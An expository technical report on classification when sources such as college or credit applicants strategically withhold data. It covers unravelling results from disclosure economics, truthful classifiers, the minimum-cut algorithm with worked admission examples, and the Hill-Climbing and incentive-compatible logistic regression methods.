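# Classification when data may be strategically withheld: robust algorithms, their guarantees and their limits

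## What it means to withhold data, and when withholding is a problem

Classification with strategically withheld data is the problem of sorting cases into categories when whoever supplies the data can leave some of it out. The standard example is college admission in the United States, where many colleges have asked applicants for a score on at least one of two standardised tests, the SAT and the ACT. One applicant takes both, does well on the first and badly on the second, and sends in only the good score. Another takes a single test, because her school required that one or because the date of the other did not suit her. Their files look the same to the admissions office. Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2021) developed the best-known algorithms for the problem with this example in mind, in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*.

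Suppose the college leaves the decision to a classifier, a rule that takes the recorded attributes of a case, called features, and returns a category. Here the features might include an SAT score, and the categories are accept and reject. The college fits the rule to training data, meaning past files for which it knows the right decision, and then applies it to new applicants. The college is the decision maker, the party that trains or applies the classifier. The applicant is the source, the party that holds the data and chooses what to hand over. In this report, withholding means leaving out true data without altering or inventing any. Data can also be missing for reasons unrelated to any wish to influence the decision, such as when an applicant couldn't make the test date. This is called natural missingness.

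The problem arises even when each score can only be high or low. The college's records might indicate that it should accept people with a high ACT score and no SAT score, and reject people with a high ACT score and a low SAT score. It cannot do both, because anyone in the second group can withhold the SAT score and join the first.

### What, when and why

A source can withhold features of its own file, such as test scores. Krishnaswamy and colleagues mention law schools that let applicants choose between two entrance exams, and universities that, during the pandemic, let students convert a course to pass/fail when they often already knew how they had done. A source can also withhold whole examples. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, cite earlier work in which a person's record consists of many samples, such as grades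 or timely payments, and the person picks which to submit. An organisation may even withhold an entire dataset from a model it is supposed to train with others.

When sources withhold data matters as much as how much they withhold. If they withhold only at the time of the decision, the decision maker has learned from honest records and needs to doubt only the new file. If they withhold before training, the classifier itself changes, and the decision maker may have no honest records to compare with the withheld ones. The same omission can do both kinds of harm. Information left out of a college application can affect that year's admission decision, and then affect the classifier when the college retrains it on those applications.

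Applicants also differ from attackers in motive, because an applicant wants a good outcome in her own case and does not care about the classifier's accuracy, while an attacker wants the classifier to fail. Krishnaswamy and colleagues contrast their applicants with the attacker in a 2006 model by Globerson and Roweis. That attacker blanks out up to a fixed number of features, such as pixels in an image, in whatever way hurts the classifier most, and will push a case toward either category as long as the answer is wrong. An applicant pushes only toward acceptance, which sometimes corrects a mistake. A qualified applicant whom the classifier would reject on her full file may get in on a partial one.

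| Source | What it withholds | When | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant facing a finished classifier | Features of its own case | At the decision | To gain acceptance |
| Applicant whose file later becomes training data | Features of its own case | At one decision, and so before the next training | To gain acceptance |
| Advocate for a client or product | Examples | At the decision | To win the decision |
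| Attacker | Training examples | Before training | To damage the model |
| Organisation sharing a model with others | All or part of a dataset | Before training | To protect its own interests |

The algorithms of Krishnaswamy and colleagues address the setting in the top row, where applicants withhold features only at the time of the decision and the training data are truthful.

### Unravelling, and how natural missingness stops it

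Withholding information does not always benefit the person who withholds it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why with the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may label the box vaguely or leave it blank but may not lie. A buyer should conclude that a blank box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Buyers assume the lowest number consistent with the label, so the seller does best to state the true number.

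The argument is called unravelling because sources leave the silent pool in order, starting with the strongest. Smith illustrates it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with student grades spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students with 3.8 or better disclose at first, the silent students average 2.9, and everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would look better by disclosing. Once they do, the silent average drops to 2.45, and the students above that average disclose next. This continues down to 2.0, where the weakest student does equally well by disclosing or staying silent.

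Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", and the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only k observations out of a larger known number. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the k most favourable observations, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one shown. The withheld data don't mislead the buyer, because the buyer knows how many observations exist.

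The whole argument depends on that knowledge. Milgrom acknowledged that his model let the buyer verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know". He suggested making the number of observations random and unverifiable instead, but did not pursue it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information whose release would move the share price without changing future earnings. In the version that Smith teaches, there is some probability that a manager has no information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. Investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is ignorant or hiding bad news, so the share price reflects both possibilities. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the model further and noticed a way to detect withholding. If investors learn bad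 news from elsewhere and the manager then releases figures showing that things are less bad than they feared, the manager had been withholding those figures.

A small calculation shows how far natural missingness protects those who hide. Let quality be uniform between 0 and 1. A share q of sources has no evidence of its quality, whatever that quality is. The rest hold proof and may show it or stay silent. The decision maker values a source that discloses at its true quality, and a silent one at the average quality of everyone who is silent. Holders of evidence will disclose above some threshold t and stay silent below it. The silent are therefore the share q without evidence, who average 1/2, and the share (1 − q)t who hide, who average t/2. The value of silence is

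[q · 1/2 + (1 − q)t · t/2] / [q + (1 − q)t].

A source whose quality is exactly t must be indifferent between showing and hiding, so this value equals t. Multiplying out gives

(1 − q)t² + 2qt − q = 0,

and the positive root is

t = √q / (1 + √q).

With q = 0 the threshold is 0 and everyone discloses, as Grossman and Milgrom predicted. With q = 0.25 it is 1/3, and the worst third of those who hold evidence hide it successfully. Smith proves more generally that for a continuous distribution of quality on an interval there is exactly one threshold, which lies below the population average and rises with the share of the uninformed.

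Even a little natural missingness can lead to much more withholding, so a decision maker cannot dismiss withholding just because gaps in the honest data are rare. Substituting t into q + (1 − q)t gives √q, the share of all sources that are silent. If one source in a hundred truly lacks evidence, then one in ten is silent, and nine out of ten silent sources are hiding something.

A cost of disclosing can also stop unravelling. If everyone is known to hold evidence but showing it costs c, with c below 1/2, the threshold for the same uniform population is 2c, so a cost of 0.1 leads the bottom fifth to withhold. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats the two obstacles as one, since a source without evidence behaves like a source for whom disclosure is infinitely expensive. The paper also shows that full disclosure can survive a positive cost, contrary to a common claim,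 when very bad outcomes are frequent enough that being grouped with them is worse than bearing the cost. Test scores already in hand cost little to send, so natural missingness is the more plausible reason for unravelling to stop in that case.

Unlike Grossman's buyers, a decision maker using a classifier fixes the rule beforehand and can treat missing data more harshly than the average silent source deserves. When nobody's data are naturally missing, Krishnaswamy and colleagues observe, the college can reject every incomplete file, and every applicant will then send a complete one. When some data are naturally missing, the same policy punishes people who have nothing to hide. In the uniform example with q = 0.25, valuing silence at zero makes everyone who has evidence disclose it, but it also assigns zero to the quarter of the population who have none, whose average quality is 1/2. Colleges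 may also choose to be lenient for their own reasons. *Test-Optional Admissions* (Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, 2024) models a college that announces what score it will assume for applicants who send none. A low enough assumed score leads every applicant who has a score to submit it, while a generous one lets many withhold theirs, which is consistent with reports that fewer than half of early-decision applicants in autumn 2022 submitted scores.

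### The reporting relation and truthful classifiers

To design a classifier for this situation, we must specify which files a source can report. A file x is a list of feature values, with an asterisk wherever a value is missing. Krishnaswamy and colleagues write x → x' when x' is x with some features dropped, possibly none. An applicant with scores (low, high) can report (low, high), (\*, high), (low, \*) or, if the college allows it, (\*, \*). An applicant whose true file is (\*, high) cannot report (low, high), because she has no first score to send. The relation is transitive, meaning that if x → x' and x' → x'', then x → x''. This holds because dropping features in two steps is the same as dropping them all at once.

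Let f(x) be 1 if the classifier accepts the file x and 0 if it rejects it. A source that knows f makes its best response, the report that gives it the most favourable outcome, so a source with true file x receives the largest value of f(x') over all x' with x → x'. If y is the correct decision for that source, the strategic error of f is

Pr[ y ≠ max f(x') over all x' with x → x' ],

the error rate measured after every source has made its best response. The usual error rate, Pr[y ≠ f(x)], assumes complete reports and can look far better than what the college will experience.

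A classifier is truthful if f(x) ≥ f(x') whenever x → x'. Dropping features then never improves the outcome, so sources lose nothing by sending everything, and strategic error equals the usual error rate. But a truthful classifier can accept an incomplete file only if it also accepts every fuller file that could be cut down to it, so one that accepts an empty file must accept everybody. In Krishnaswamy and colleagues' example, a minimum-cut algorithm finds the classifier with the least strategic error. That classifier rejects applicants who took only the ACT and scored high, although most of them deserve a place, because accepting them would also let in everyone with a high ACT score and a low SAT score. Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that such rules can hurt groups that tend to have more missing data, just as some immigrants cannot get a credit card because they have no credit history.

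One might hope to do better with a classifier that is not truthful, by anticipating what sources will hide and setting the rule accordingly. For this relation the hope is empty. The revelation principle, a standard result in the design of rules for self-interested participants, guarantees that some truthful classifier does equally well. The proof is short. Take any classifier f and define a new one by

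f'(x) = max f(x') over all x' with x → x'.

The new classifier f' gives each complete file the outcome that its owner would have obtained from f by withholding optimally. To see that f' is truthful, suppose x₁ → x₂. By transitivity, a source with file x₁ can make every report that a source with file x₂ can make. The maximum that defines f'(x₁) therefore includes every report in the maximum that defines f'(x₂), so f'(x₁) ≥ f'(x₂). Every source ends up with the same decision under f' as under f, so the two classifiers have the same strategic error, and a designer can consider only truthful classifiers without raising the lowest achievable strategic error.

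The conclusion fails without transitivity. Take three files with x₁ → x₂ and x₂ → x₃, but suppose that a source with x₁ cannot report x₃. The decision maker wants to reject x₁ and accept the other two. No truthful classifier can do this, because one that accepts x₂ must also accept x₁. A classifier that accepts only x₃ succeeds, because the source with x₂ reports x₃ and is accepted, while the source with x₁ cannot report x₃.

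Such cases are easy to create by accident. Imagine a college that lets each applicant omit at most one of three grades. A student with all three can pass for someone with two, and a student with two can pass for someone with one, but the student with three cannot pass for someone with one. A college might adopt this cap to limit gaming, but it breaks the relation on which the proof depends. Zhang and colleagues show that once the revelation principle fails, finding the best rule is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method works in all cases unless a large class of problems widely thought intractable can also be solved efficiently. This holds even when there are only two outcomes and all sources want the same one.

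The definition of strategic error also assumes that sources know the classifier and respond to it perfectly. Real applicants often do not, so an untruthful classifier's actual error may be higher or lower than its strategic error. Truthful classifiers are less affected, because an applicant can respond well without knowing the details of the rule, as long as she believes that sending everything is safe.

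### Withholding compared with changing data at a cost

Most research on strategic classification, the study of classifiers whose subjects respond to them, assumes instead that people can change their data at a cost. In the standard model, which Podimata sets out in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, a person can report or acquire any feature values, and the cost is often proportional to the distance between the true values and the new ones. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) still works this way, with rejected applicants looking for the lowest-cost change that flips the decision. A decision maker who knows the costs can sometimes raise the acceptance threshold by as much as applicants could raise their scores at a cost they could bear. This defence doesn't work against withholding, because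 dropping a score has no cost. However, an applicant who can only withhold cannot turn a low score into a high one, and the designer need not guess at a cost function, which Krishnaswamy and colleagues count as an advantage of their approach. Some people may be able to both withhold and alter data. *Discriminant Analysis with Strategically Manipulated Data* develops defences for linear classifiers against people who hide attributes such as age or income, then combines them with defences against people who distort them. A classifier that is truthful in the sense defined above protects only against hiding, so its guarantee does not cover an applicant who can forge a missing test score.

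## Applicants who hide a test score: computing the best possible classifier

A college that considers only truthful classifiers still has to find the best one. With n possible files, there are 2ⁿ ways to sort them into accept and reject, which is more than a million when n is 20. Krishnaswamy and colleagues showed that the college doesn't have to try them all. If it knows how common each kind of file is and how many applicants with that file deserve a place, it can turn the search into a minimum-cut problem, which computers solve quickly. As before, this assumes that applicants withhold features only when the college is deciding on them, and that nothing was withheld from its past records.

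### What a minimum cut is

A flow network is like a system of one-way pipes that carries water from a starting point s to an end point t. Each pipe, or edge, has a capacity, which is the most water it can carry per minute. A cut divides the points of the network into two groups, one containing s and the other containing t. Its capacity is the total capacity of the edges that lead from the group with s to the group with t. Edges that lead the other way do not count.

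Blocking all the counted edges would stop the water, so no flow can exceed the capacity of any cut. A minimum cut is a cut with the smallest capacity, and by a theorem from the 1950s, this capacity equals the largest possible flow. To check that a flow is the largest possible and a cut is the smallest, it is enough to show that they are the same size.

A cut is useful here because it sorts points into two groups, as a classifier sorts files into two categories. With well-chosen capacities, the capacity of a cut equals the error of the matching classifier. An edge of infinite capacity can also rule out a sorting, since no minimum cut will cross that edge if a cut of finite capacity exists.

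### Building the network

For each possible file x, let pos(x) be the share of all applicants who have x as their true file and deserve acceptance, and let neg(x) be the share who have x and deserve rejection. These shares, or masses, add up to 1 over all files. The network has one point for each file, plus s and t, and three kinds of edge:

- from s to x, with capacity neg(x), for every file x
- from x to t, with capacity pos(x), for every file x
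- from x to x', with infinite capacity, whenever an applicant with file x can report x'

The college accepts the files that the cut groups with t and rejects those that it groups with s.

To see why the cheapest cut gives the best classifier, take the finite edges first. If the college accepts x, then x lies with t, and the edge from s to x crosses the cut. This adds neg(x), the share of applicants whom the college wrongly accepts on that file. If the college rejects x, the edge from x to t crosses instead and adds pos(x), the share whom it wrongly rejects. Every file contributes exactly one of the two amounts, so when no infinite edge crosses, the capacity of the cut is

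Σ neg(x) over accepted files + Σ pos(x) over rejected files,

which is the classifier's error rate on honest reports.

An infinite edge from x to x' crosses the cut only when x lies with s and x' lies with t. This means the college rejects the fuller file and accepts the trimmed one, which a truthful classifier may not do. Cuts of finite capacity therefore correspond one-to-one with truthful classifiers. At least one such cut exists, because rejecting everybody is truthful. The minimum cut gives the truthful classifier with the least error. Since nobody gains by withholding from a truthful classifier, its strategic error is the same, and by the revelation principle no untruthful classifier has a lower strategic error.

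The network needs edges only for omissions of a single feature, so long as it includes all the files in between. If x can drop one feature to become x', and x' can drop another to become x'', the edges from x to x' and from x' to x'' already prevent the college from rejecting x and accepting x''.

The main text runs the infinite edges from x to x', as above, but the proof in the supplement by Krishnaswamy and colleagues prints them from x' to x. With these capacities, the main text is right. A reversed edge would let the college reject a full file while accepting a trimmed one, which applicants can exploit. It would also stop the college from accepting the full file while rejecting the trimmed one, even though that does no harm.

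### One test, worked in full

Suppose the college looks at a single test, on which a score is either high or low. Some applicants never took it. The population looks like this:

| True file | Deserve acceptance | Deserve rejection |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Low score | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| No score | 0.20 | 0.15 |

If everyone reported honestly, the college would follow the majority in each row, accepting applicants with a high score or no score and rejecting those with a low score. Its error would be 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.25.

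Once low scorers know this rule, they hide their scores and the college accepts them too. It then accepts everyone, including every applicant who deserves rejection, so the strategic error is 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.45. If the college had tested the rule only on past applicants who reported their scores honestly, it would have expected little more than half that error.

The network has infinite-capacity edges from "high" to "none" and from "low" to "none". Of the eight ways to accept or reject the three files, three accept "none" while rejecting at least one of the others, so their cuts have infinite capacity. The other five are the truthful classifiers.

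| College accepts | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Low only | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| High only | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| High and low | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Everyone | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |

The minimum cut accepts only applicants who show a high score, with an error of 0.30.

A flow of the same size shows that no truthful classifier can do better. It carries 0.05 from s through "high" to t, 0.05 from s through "low" to t, and 0.20 from s through "low" and then "none" to t. These amounts respect every capacity and add up to 0.30. The last path also explains the loss, because it pairs 0.20 of undeserving low scorers with 0.20 of deserving applicants who have no score. No truthful classifier can be right about both members of a pair, because accepting the applicant without a score means accepting the low scorer too.

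In the same example, the misprinted edge would produce the rule that low scorers exploit by hiding their scores. With the infinite edges reversed, the minimum cut accepts "high" and "none", at an apparent loss of 0.25.

### The price of robustness and who pays it

The price of robustness is the extra error the college accepts to guard against withholding. It equals the lowest achievable strategic error minus the lowest error the college could reach if everyone reported honestly. Here it is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05, or five more mistakes per hundred applicants. That seems small next to the error of 0.45 the college would have if it ignored withholding.

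But although the total changes little, the mistakes fall on very different people. Moving from the honest rule to the robust one means rejecting everyone without a score. The college gains 0.15 by turning away undeserving applicants and loses 0.20 by turning away deserving ones, for a net loss of 0.05. The deserving applicants it turns away are more than a third of all those who deserve a place, and they withheld nothing, because they never took the test. High scorers are still admitted and low scorers are still rejected, as under the honest rule.

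The method treats wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances as equally bad. If the college disagrees, it can multiply every pos(x) by a weight before computing the cut. In this example, the robust rule wrongly rejects 0.25 and wrongly accepts 0.05, while accepting everyone wrongly accepts 0.45. If the college considers a wrongful rejection more than 1.6 times as bad as a wrongful acceptance, the minimum cut accepts everyone, and the test no longer affects the decision.

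A change in the population can cause the same switch. If the college accepts applicants without a score, it must also accept low scorers. Wrongful acceptances then rise by 0.25 and wrongful rejections fall by 0.05, a net increase in error of 0.20. Accepting applicants without a score therefore reduces total error only if deserving untested applicants outnumber undeserving ones by more than 0.20 of the whole population. In the example, the difference is 0.05. With the same 0.35 of applicants untested, about 79% of them would have to be deserving for the college to accept them, compared with 57% in the example.

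Strategic withholding adds no error when no scores are naturally missing. If every applicant took the test, the last row of the first table would be empty. Both finite edges at "none" would then have zero capacity, so placing that point with s would add nothing to the cut. The infinite edges would lead into the group with s and never cross the cut. The college would accept high scores and reject both low scores and applicants who show no score. Its error would be 0.10 out of the remaining 0.65, about 15%, whether or not applicants hide their scores.

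The same reasoning limits how many extra mistakes robustness can cause when few applicants' true files are incomplete. The college can always use a truthful rule that judges complete files on their merits and rejects all incomplete ones. This rule makes more mistakes than the best rule for honest reports only on incomplete files where deserving applicants outnumber undeserving ones, and the number of extra mistakes is the difference between the two groups. Robustness therefore raises the error rate by at most the share of applicants whose true files are incomplete. If one applicant in a hundred truly lacks a score, it adds at most one mistake per hundred applicants.

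The college could also try to verify who took the test. If the testing company confirmed which applicants had no score, low scorers could no longer pass as untested. This would remove the edge from "low" to "none" and reduce the loss caused by withholding to zero. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds audits and penalties to classifier design, although its applicants fake features rather than withhold them.

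### Two tests

Krishnaswamy and colleagues give numbers for their example of the SAT and the ACT. Each file lists the SAT score first, then the ACT score. There are eight possible files, excluding the empty one, and each is the true file of one applicant in eight. The chance that an applicant deserves a place is 0.9 for (high, high), 0.7 for (high, low), 0.3 for (low, high) and 0.1 for (low, low). For applicants who took only one test, it is 0.6 if they scored high and 0.2 if they scored low.

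If applicants reported honestly, the college would accept the four files with a chance above one half, and its error would be 0.25. But applicants with a low SAT score and a high ACT score would then withhold the SAT score, raising the error to 0.30. The classifier given by the minimum cut rejects applicants who report only a high ACT score. Its error is 0.275, which is 0.025 higher than under honest reporting.

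In this example, applicants who took only the SAT are as common as those who took only the ACT, and high scorers in the two groups are equally likely to deserve a place. The robust rule can accept high scorers who took only the SAT because the applicants who could imitate them by hiding an ACT score have (high, high) or (high, low), and the college wants to admit both. An applicant's chance of admission therefore depends on the scores of others who could imitate her, even if she has no score to hide.

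### More than two outcomes

Universities also use waiting lists and scholarships. Zhang and colleagues extend the minimum cut to any number of outcomes, provided all applicants rank them in the same order. Each kind of applicant gets a chain of edges from s to t, with one edge per outcome, ordered from least to most desirable. The capacity of an edge is the cost to the university of giving that outcome to that kind of applicant, so a scholarship for a weak applicant can cost more than a place on the waiting list. Each kind of applicant receives the outcome whose edge is cut.

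Infinite edges between the chains ensure that anyone who can pass for another applicant gets an outcome at least as good as that applicant's. For example, if untested applicants go on the waiting list, low scorers must get the waiting list or better. In this layout a better outcome leaves more of the chain with s, so the infinite edges run from the reported file to the true one. They run the other way in the two-outcome network, which may explain the reversed edge in the supplement. With n kinds of applicant and m outcomes, the network has about mn points and at most about mn² edges.

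With three or more outcomes, a lottery can do better than any fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two kinds of applicant who can imitate each other, and three outcomes worth 1, 2 and 3 to both. The decision maker must give the first kind the middle outcome and never give it to the second. No fixed rule can do this, because all applicants would choose the report that earned the better outcome. But the decision maker can give the second kind a coin toss between the worst and best outcomes. This is worth 2 on average, the same as the middle outcome, so neither kind gains by imitating the other.

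Lotteries do not help when the only outcomes are accept and reject. The same paper shows that a fixed rule is enough whenever the decision maker's cost is a convex function of the outcome's value to the applicant (its graph never bends downwards). With two outcomes the graph is a straight line, which meets this condition. In the one-test example, a college that admitted untested applicants with probability r would have to admit low scorers with at least the same probability. Its error would be at least 0.30 + 0.15r, so the best choice is r = 0.

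In this extension, finding the best fixed rule becomes NP-hard if applicants rank the outcomes differently, even with only three outcomes. Zhang and colleagues also consider costs that depend on everyone's outcomes together, such as the overhead of running a scholarship scheme. Their efficient algorithm requires these costs to be submodular: if two policies are replaced by one that gives each kind of applicant the better of its two outcomes and another that gives the worse, the total cost must not rise. The overhead meets this condition, but a strict limit on places, which most selective colleges have, does not, because two admission lists that each fill the class can combine into one that overfills it.

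### What the college has to know

Computing the cut is difficult only because the network can be very large. *Almost-Optimal Approximation Algorithms for Global Minimum Cut in Directed Graphs* (2025) relies on a 2023 algorithm that finds an exact minimum cut between s and t in time only slightly more than proportional to the number of edges. But a feature with two possible values has three possible entries, counting a missing one, so k such features produce 3ᵏ files. The four credit data sets on which Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested their methods have between 15 and 64 features. Even if every feature took only two values, there would be about 14 million files with 15 features and about 3 × 10³⁰ with 64.

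The college also has to know pos(x) and neg(x) for each of these files. In practice it has a limited number of past records. It can build the network from the files in those records, using the observed shares as capacities, so the network is no larger than the data. But the guarantee then applies only to those records, and the population they came from may differ.

How many records are enough? Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, study a college that picks the rule with the least strategic error on its records. To come within ε of the best rule available, except with probability δ, it needs a number of honest records in proportion to

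(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

and no other method can manage with fewer by more than a constant factor. Here d measures how flexible the available rules are. It is the size of the largest set of files that they can sort in every possible way, once applicants have made their best responses.

For truthful classifiers, d is the size of the largest set of files in which none can be reported as another. If x can be reported as x', one of the four ways to sort the pair is forbidden, so a set containing both cannot be sorted in every possible way. In the one-test example d is 2, since "high" and "low" cannot be reported as each other but both can be reported as "none". If nobody could withhold anything, all eight ways to sort the three files would be available and d would be 3. Once applicants can withhold, every rule has the same effect as one of the five truthful ones, even if the college does not require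 truthfulness. With fewer distinct rules to choose from, the best one is slightly easier to learn. Zhang and Conitzer describe truthfulness as a form of regularisation, a restriction that keeps a rule from fitting accidents in the data. However, d is still large when there are many features. No complete file can be reported as another, so with k two-valued features d is at least 2ᵏ, which is 32,768 for 15 features.

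More records do not help a college that ignores withholding. In the one-test example, they would only make the college more certain of the rule whose strategic error is 0.45.

Past records are also of little use unless the college knows the right decision for each one, which can be expensive to find out. Tao (2025), in *Monotone Classification with Relative Approximations*, studies how many right answers must be looked up in a closely related problem. Each case there is a point with numerical coordinates, and a point at least as high as another on every coordinate must not get a worse label. Truthful classifiers fit this description if each possible feature value has its own coordinate, set to 1 when the file shows that value and 0 otherwise, because dropping a feature can then only lower a coordinate. For the general problem, Tao proves that finding the exact optimum with a probability above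 two thirds takes a number of look-ups proportional to the number of points. Getting an error within a factor 1 + ε of the optimum takes roughly w/ε² look-ups, where w is the size of the largest set of points in which none is at least as high as another on every coordinate. For files, this is the same kind of set that determines d, but drawn only from the records at hand.

Continuous features are the worst case. Krishnaswamy and colleagues describe two features that can each take any value between 0 and 1, with some applicants missing one of them. The chance that a new applicant exactly matches a past record, even on a single feature, is zero. The network built from the records then has no infinite edges, so the minimum cut gives every past applicant the right decision. But it rejects every new applicant, because it has no information about them. Something close to this happened when the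 researchers used all the features of their credit data without grouping the values. Half the applicants in that data deserved credit, and the method was right about half the time. Grouping scores into bands lets new applicants match past records again, but the college then has to treat everyone within a band alike.

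## Credit applicants who hide features: classifiers learned from samples

The minimum-cut method decides each kind of file separately, so it has no basis for classifying a new file that matches no old one. A bank with a thousand past borrowers and twenty facts about each will see such files every day. Most classifiers avoid the problem by learning a pattern, such as "higher income means lower risk", and applying it to people who are not in the records. Krishnaswamy and colleagues propose two methods that do this without rewarding applicants who hide features. Hill-Climbing combines several ordinary classifiers, while Incentive-Compatible Logistic Regression restricts a standard credit-scoring method. Both assume that only new applicants withhold features, and that any gaps in the bank's past records are due to natural missingness.

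### Truthful classifiers as a choice of routes

Suppose a bank offers several routes to a loan, each with a fixed list of features. For each route, the bank ignores any features that are not on the list. An applicant fails a route if she does not submit every feature on its list, and she gets the loan if she passes at least one route.

Write f_S(x) for the decision on a route whose list is the set S. It depends only on the features in S, and it is 0 if any of them is missing. The bank's overall rule is

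f(x) = max f_S(x) over all the routes on offer.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that a classifier is truthful exactly when it has this form.

One half of the proof shows that every such rule is truthful. Suppose the bank accepts a trimmed file x'. Then x' passes some route, so it contains everything on that route's list. The fuller file x contains the same features with the same values, so x passes the same route, and the applicant gains nothing by trimming it.

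The other half starts from any truthful classifier f and builds the routes. For each set S of features, the route rejects x if x lacks a feature in S, and otherwise cuts x down to S and applies f. No route accepts a file that f rejects, because a truthful f that rejects x also rejects every cut-down version of x. The route for exactly the features x has returns f(x), since it cuts nothing away. The maximum over the routes is therefore f(x).

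In the SAT and ACT example, the best classifier accepted everyone with a high SAT score, regardless of what the ACT score was or whether there was one. This classifier has a single route with a single feature on its list.

Under the theorem, the bank can use any method on each route, including a neural network, and the combined classifier is truthful without further checks.

### Hill-Climbing

The bank still has to train the routes, and it should train them together. If each of fifteen routes wrongly accepted one undeserving applicant in ten, and their mistakes were independent, 79% of undeserving applicants would get in through at least one route.

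Hill-Climbing trains each route with the others in view:

1. Choose n feature sets and a type of classifier, such as logistic regression. Start with any classifier of that type for each set.
2. Take one route. Set aside every past applicant whom another route accepts, because this route can't change their outcome.
3. Refit the route to make as few mistakes as possible on the applicants who remain.
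4. Do the same for each of the other routes in turn, and keep making passes until the total number of mistakes stops falling.

Convergence follows from step 2. Refitting a route doesn't change the decisions on the set-aside applicants. On the remaining applicants, the refitted route makes no more mistakes than the old one, because the old one was among the candidates. The total number of mistakes therefore never rises, and with m records it can fall at most m times.

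This argument requires the bank to update one route at a time and to use the new version at once. The printed pseudocode instead computes every new route from the old versions of the others, and the argument then fails. Suppose a bank has twelve past applicants:

- ten deserving applicants with good income and good savings
- one undeserving applicant with good income and no savings record
- one undeserving applicant with good savings and no income record

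The bank has one route for income and one for savings, and at first each accepts anyone who shows a good value. This makes two mistakes, because both undeserving applicants get in. The bank then refits the income route, setting aside the ten deserving applicants because the savings route already accepts them. The only person left with good income is undeserving, so the refitted route rejects everyone. If the bank refits the savings route from the old income route, that route also rejects everyone, for the same reason. All ten deserving applicants are now rejected, and the number of mistakes rises from two to ten. Another pass restores both original routes, and the cycle repeats forever.

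Updating in turn avoids this. Once the income route rejects everyone, the ten deserving applicants are back among those who depend on the savings route. It goes on accepting good savings, and one mistake remains. (The printed loop also has a sign reversed in its stopping test. It continues while the error rises, when it should continue while the error falls.)

Hill-Climbing can converge to a combination that is not the best one. Suppose the example also had a third route, requiring both income and savings. The best rule would use only that route and make no mistakes. But if the new route starts by rejecting everyone, Hill-Climbing can get stuck. The savings route already accepts the ten deserving applicants, so accepting them through the new route as well does not reduce mistakes, and the savings route must keep accepting them because no other route does.

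Step 3 also requires the classifier with the fewest mistakes. Logistic regression and neural networks aren't guaranteed to find it, because they minimise a smooth substitute for the number of mistakes. Krishnaswamy and colleagues found that this made little difference in practice. Training usually settled within five passes, and took 4.28 on average on the Australian credit data.

### Why the number of routes must stay small

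A classifier may do worse on new applicants than on the bank's records, and how much worse depends on its flexibility. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of cases that a class of classifiers can sort in every possible way. The college's d was defined similarly, but it allowed for best responses. Rules that accept everyone above some income have a VC dimension of 1, because they can accept or reject any one person but can't accept the poorer of two people and reject the richer. Linear classifiers on k numerical features have a VC dimension of k + 1.

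Let d now be the VC dimension of the classifiers on each route, n the number of routes and m the number of records. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new applicants is at most the error on the records plus a term of order

√[ (dn · log(dn) · log m + log(1/δ)) / m ].

The factor dn comes from treating the classifier as a decision tree. The bank can be pictured as trying the routes one after another and granting the loan as soon as one accepts. This gives a tree with n + 1 end points, and a known result shows that the VC dimension of such trees is of order dn · log(dn). The bound then follows from the VC dimension by a standard inequality.

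With k features there are 2ᵏ possible lists of features, or 16 for four features and about a million for twenty. The German credit data have twenty features but only 1,000 records, so a bank that used every list would have far more lists than borrowers. Krishnaswamy and colleagues suggest choosing a few valuable features and using all their subsets, or using only lists of one or two features.

Even then, the bound is too loose to guarantee a particular error rate. In the smaller of the Polish experiments, the bank has four numerical features and 410 training records. With linear classifiers on the 15 non-empty lists, dn is 75. The term is about 0.43 without the logarithms and more than 1 with them, before counting the unknown constant. The formula explains why adding routes is risky, but tests are needed to measure how well a given set of routes works.

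Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024) prove more generally, in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, that any class of rules learnable from honest cases remains learnable when applicants respond strategically. They first consider a decision maker that knows what each applicant can report and sees the data before and after manipulation. A bank with honest records is in much the same position, since it can work out every trimmed version of each file. The theorem guarantees that some finite number of records is enough, but a particular bank may have too few.

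### Incentive-Compatible Logistic Regression

Logistic regression gives each applicant a score,

β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ,

where the x's are feature values and the β's are numbers learned from the records. It converts a score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and accepts when this is at least one half, which means when s is at least 0.

Incentive-Compatible Logistic Regression enters a missing feature as 0 and requires every feature value and every coefficient from β₁ to βₖ to be non-negative. Each feature then adds zero or more points, so hiding one can never raise the score. The intercept β₀ is the score of an applicant who reveals no features. If it is −10, an applicant needs ten points from revealed features to get the loan.

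This classifier is truthful, so by the theorem it is also a maximum over routes. An applicant passes if some set of her features adds up to enough points, which gives one route for each of the 2ᵏ sets. But the bank has to learn only k + 1 numbers, so the method can use all 64 features in the Polish data, while Hill-Climbing has to choose among lists.

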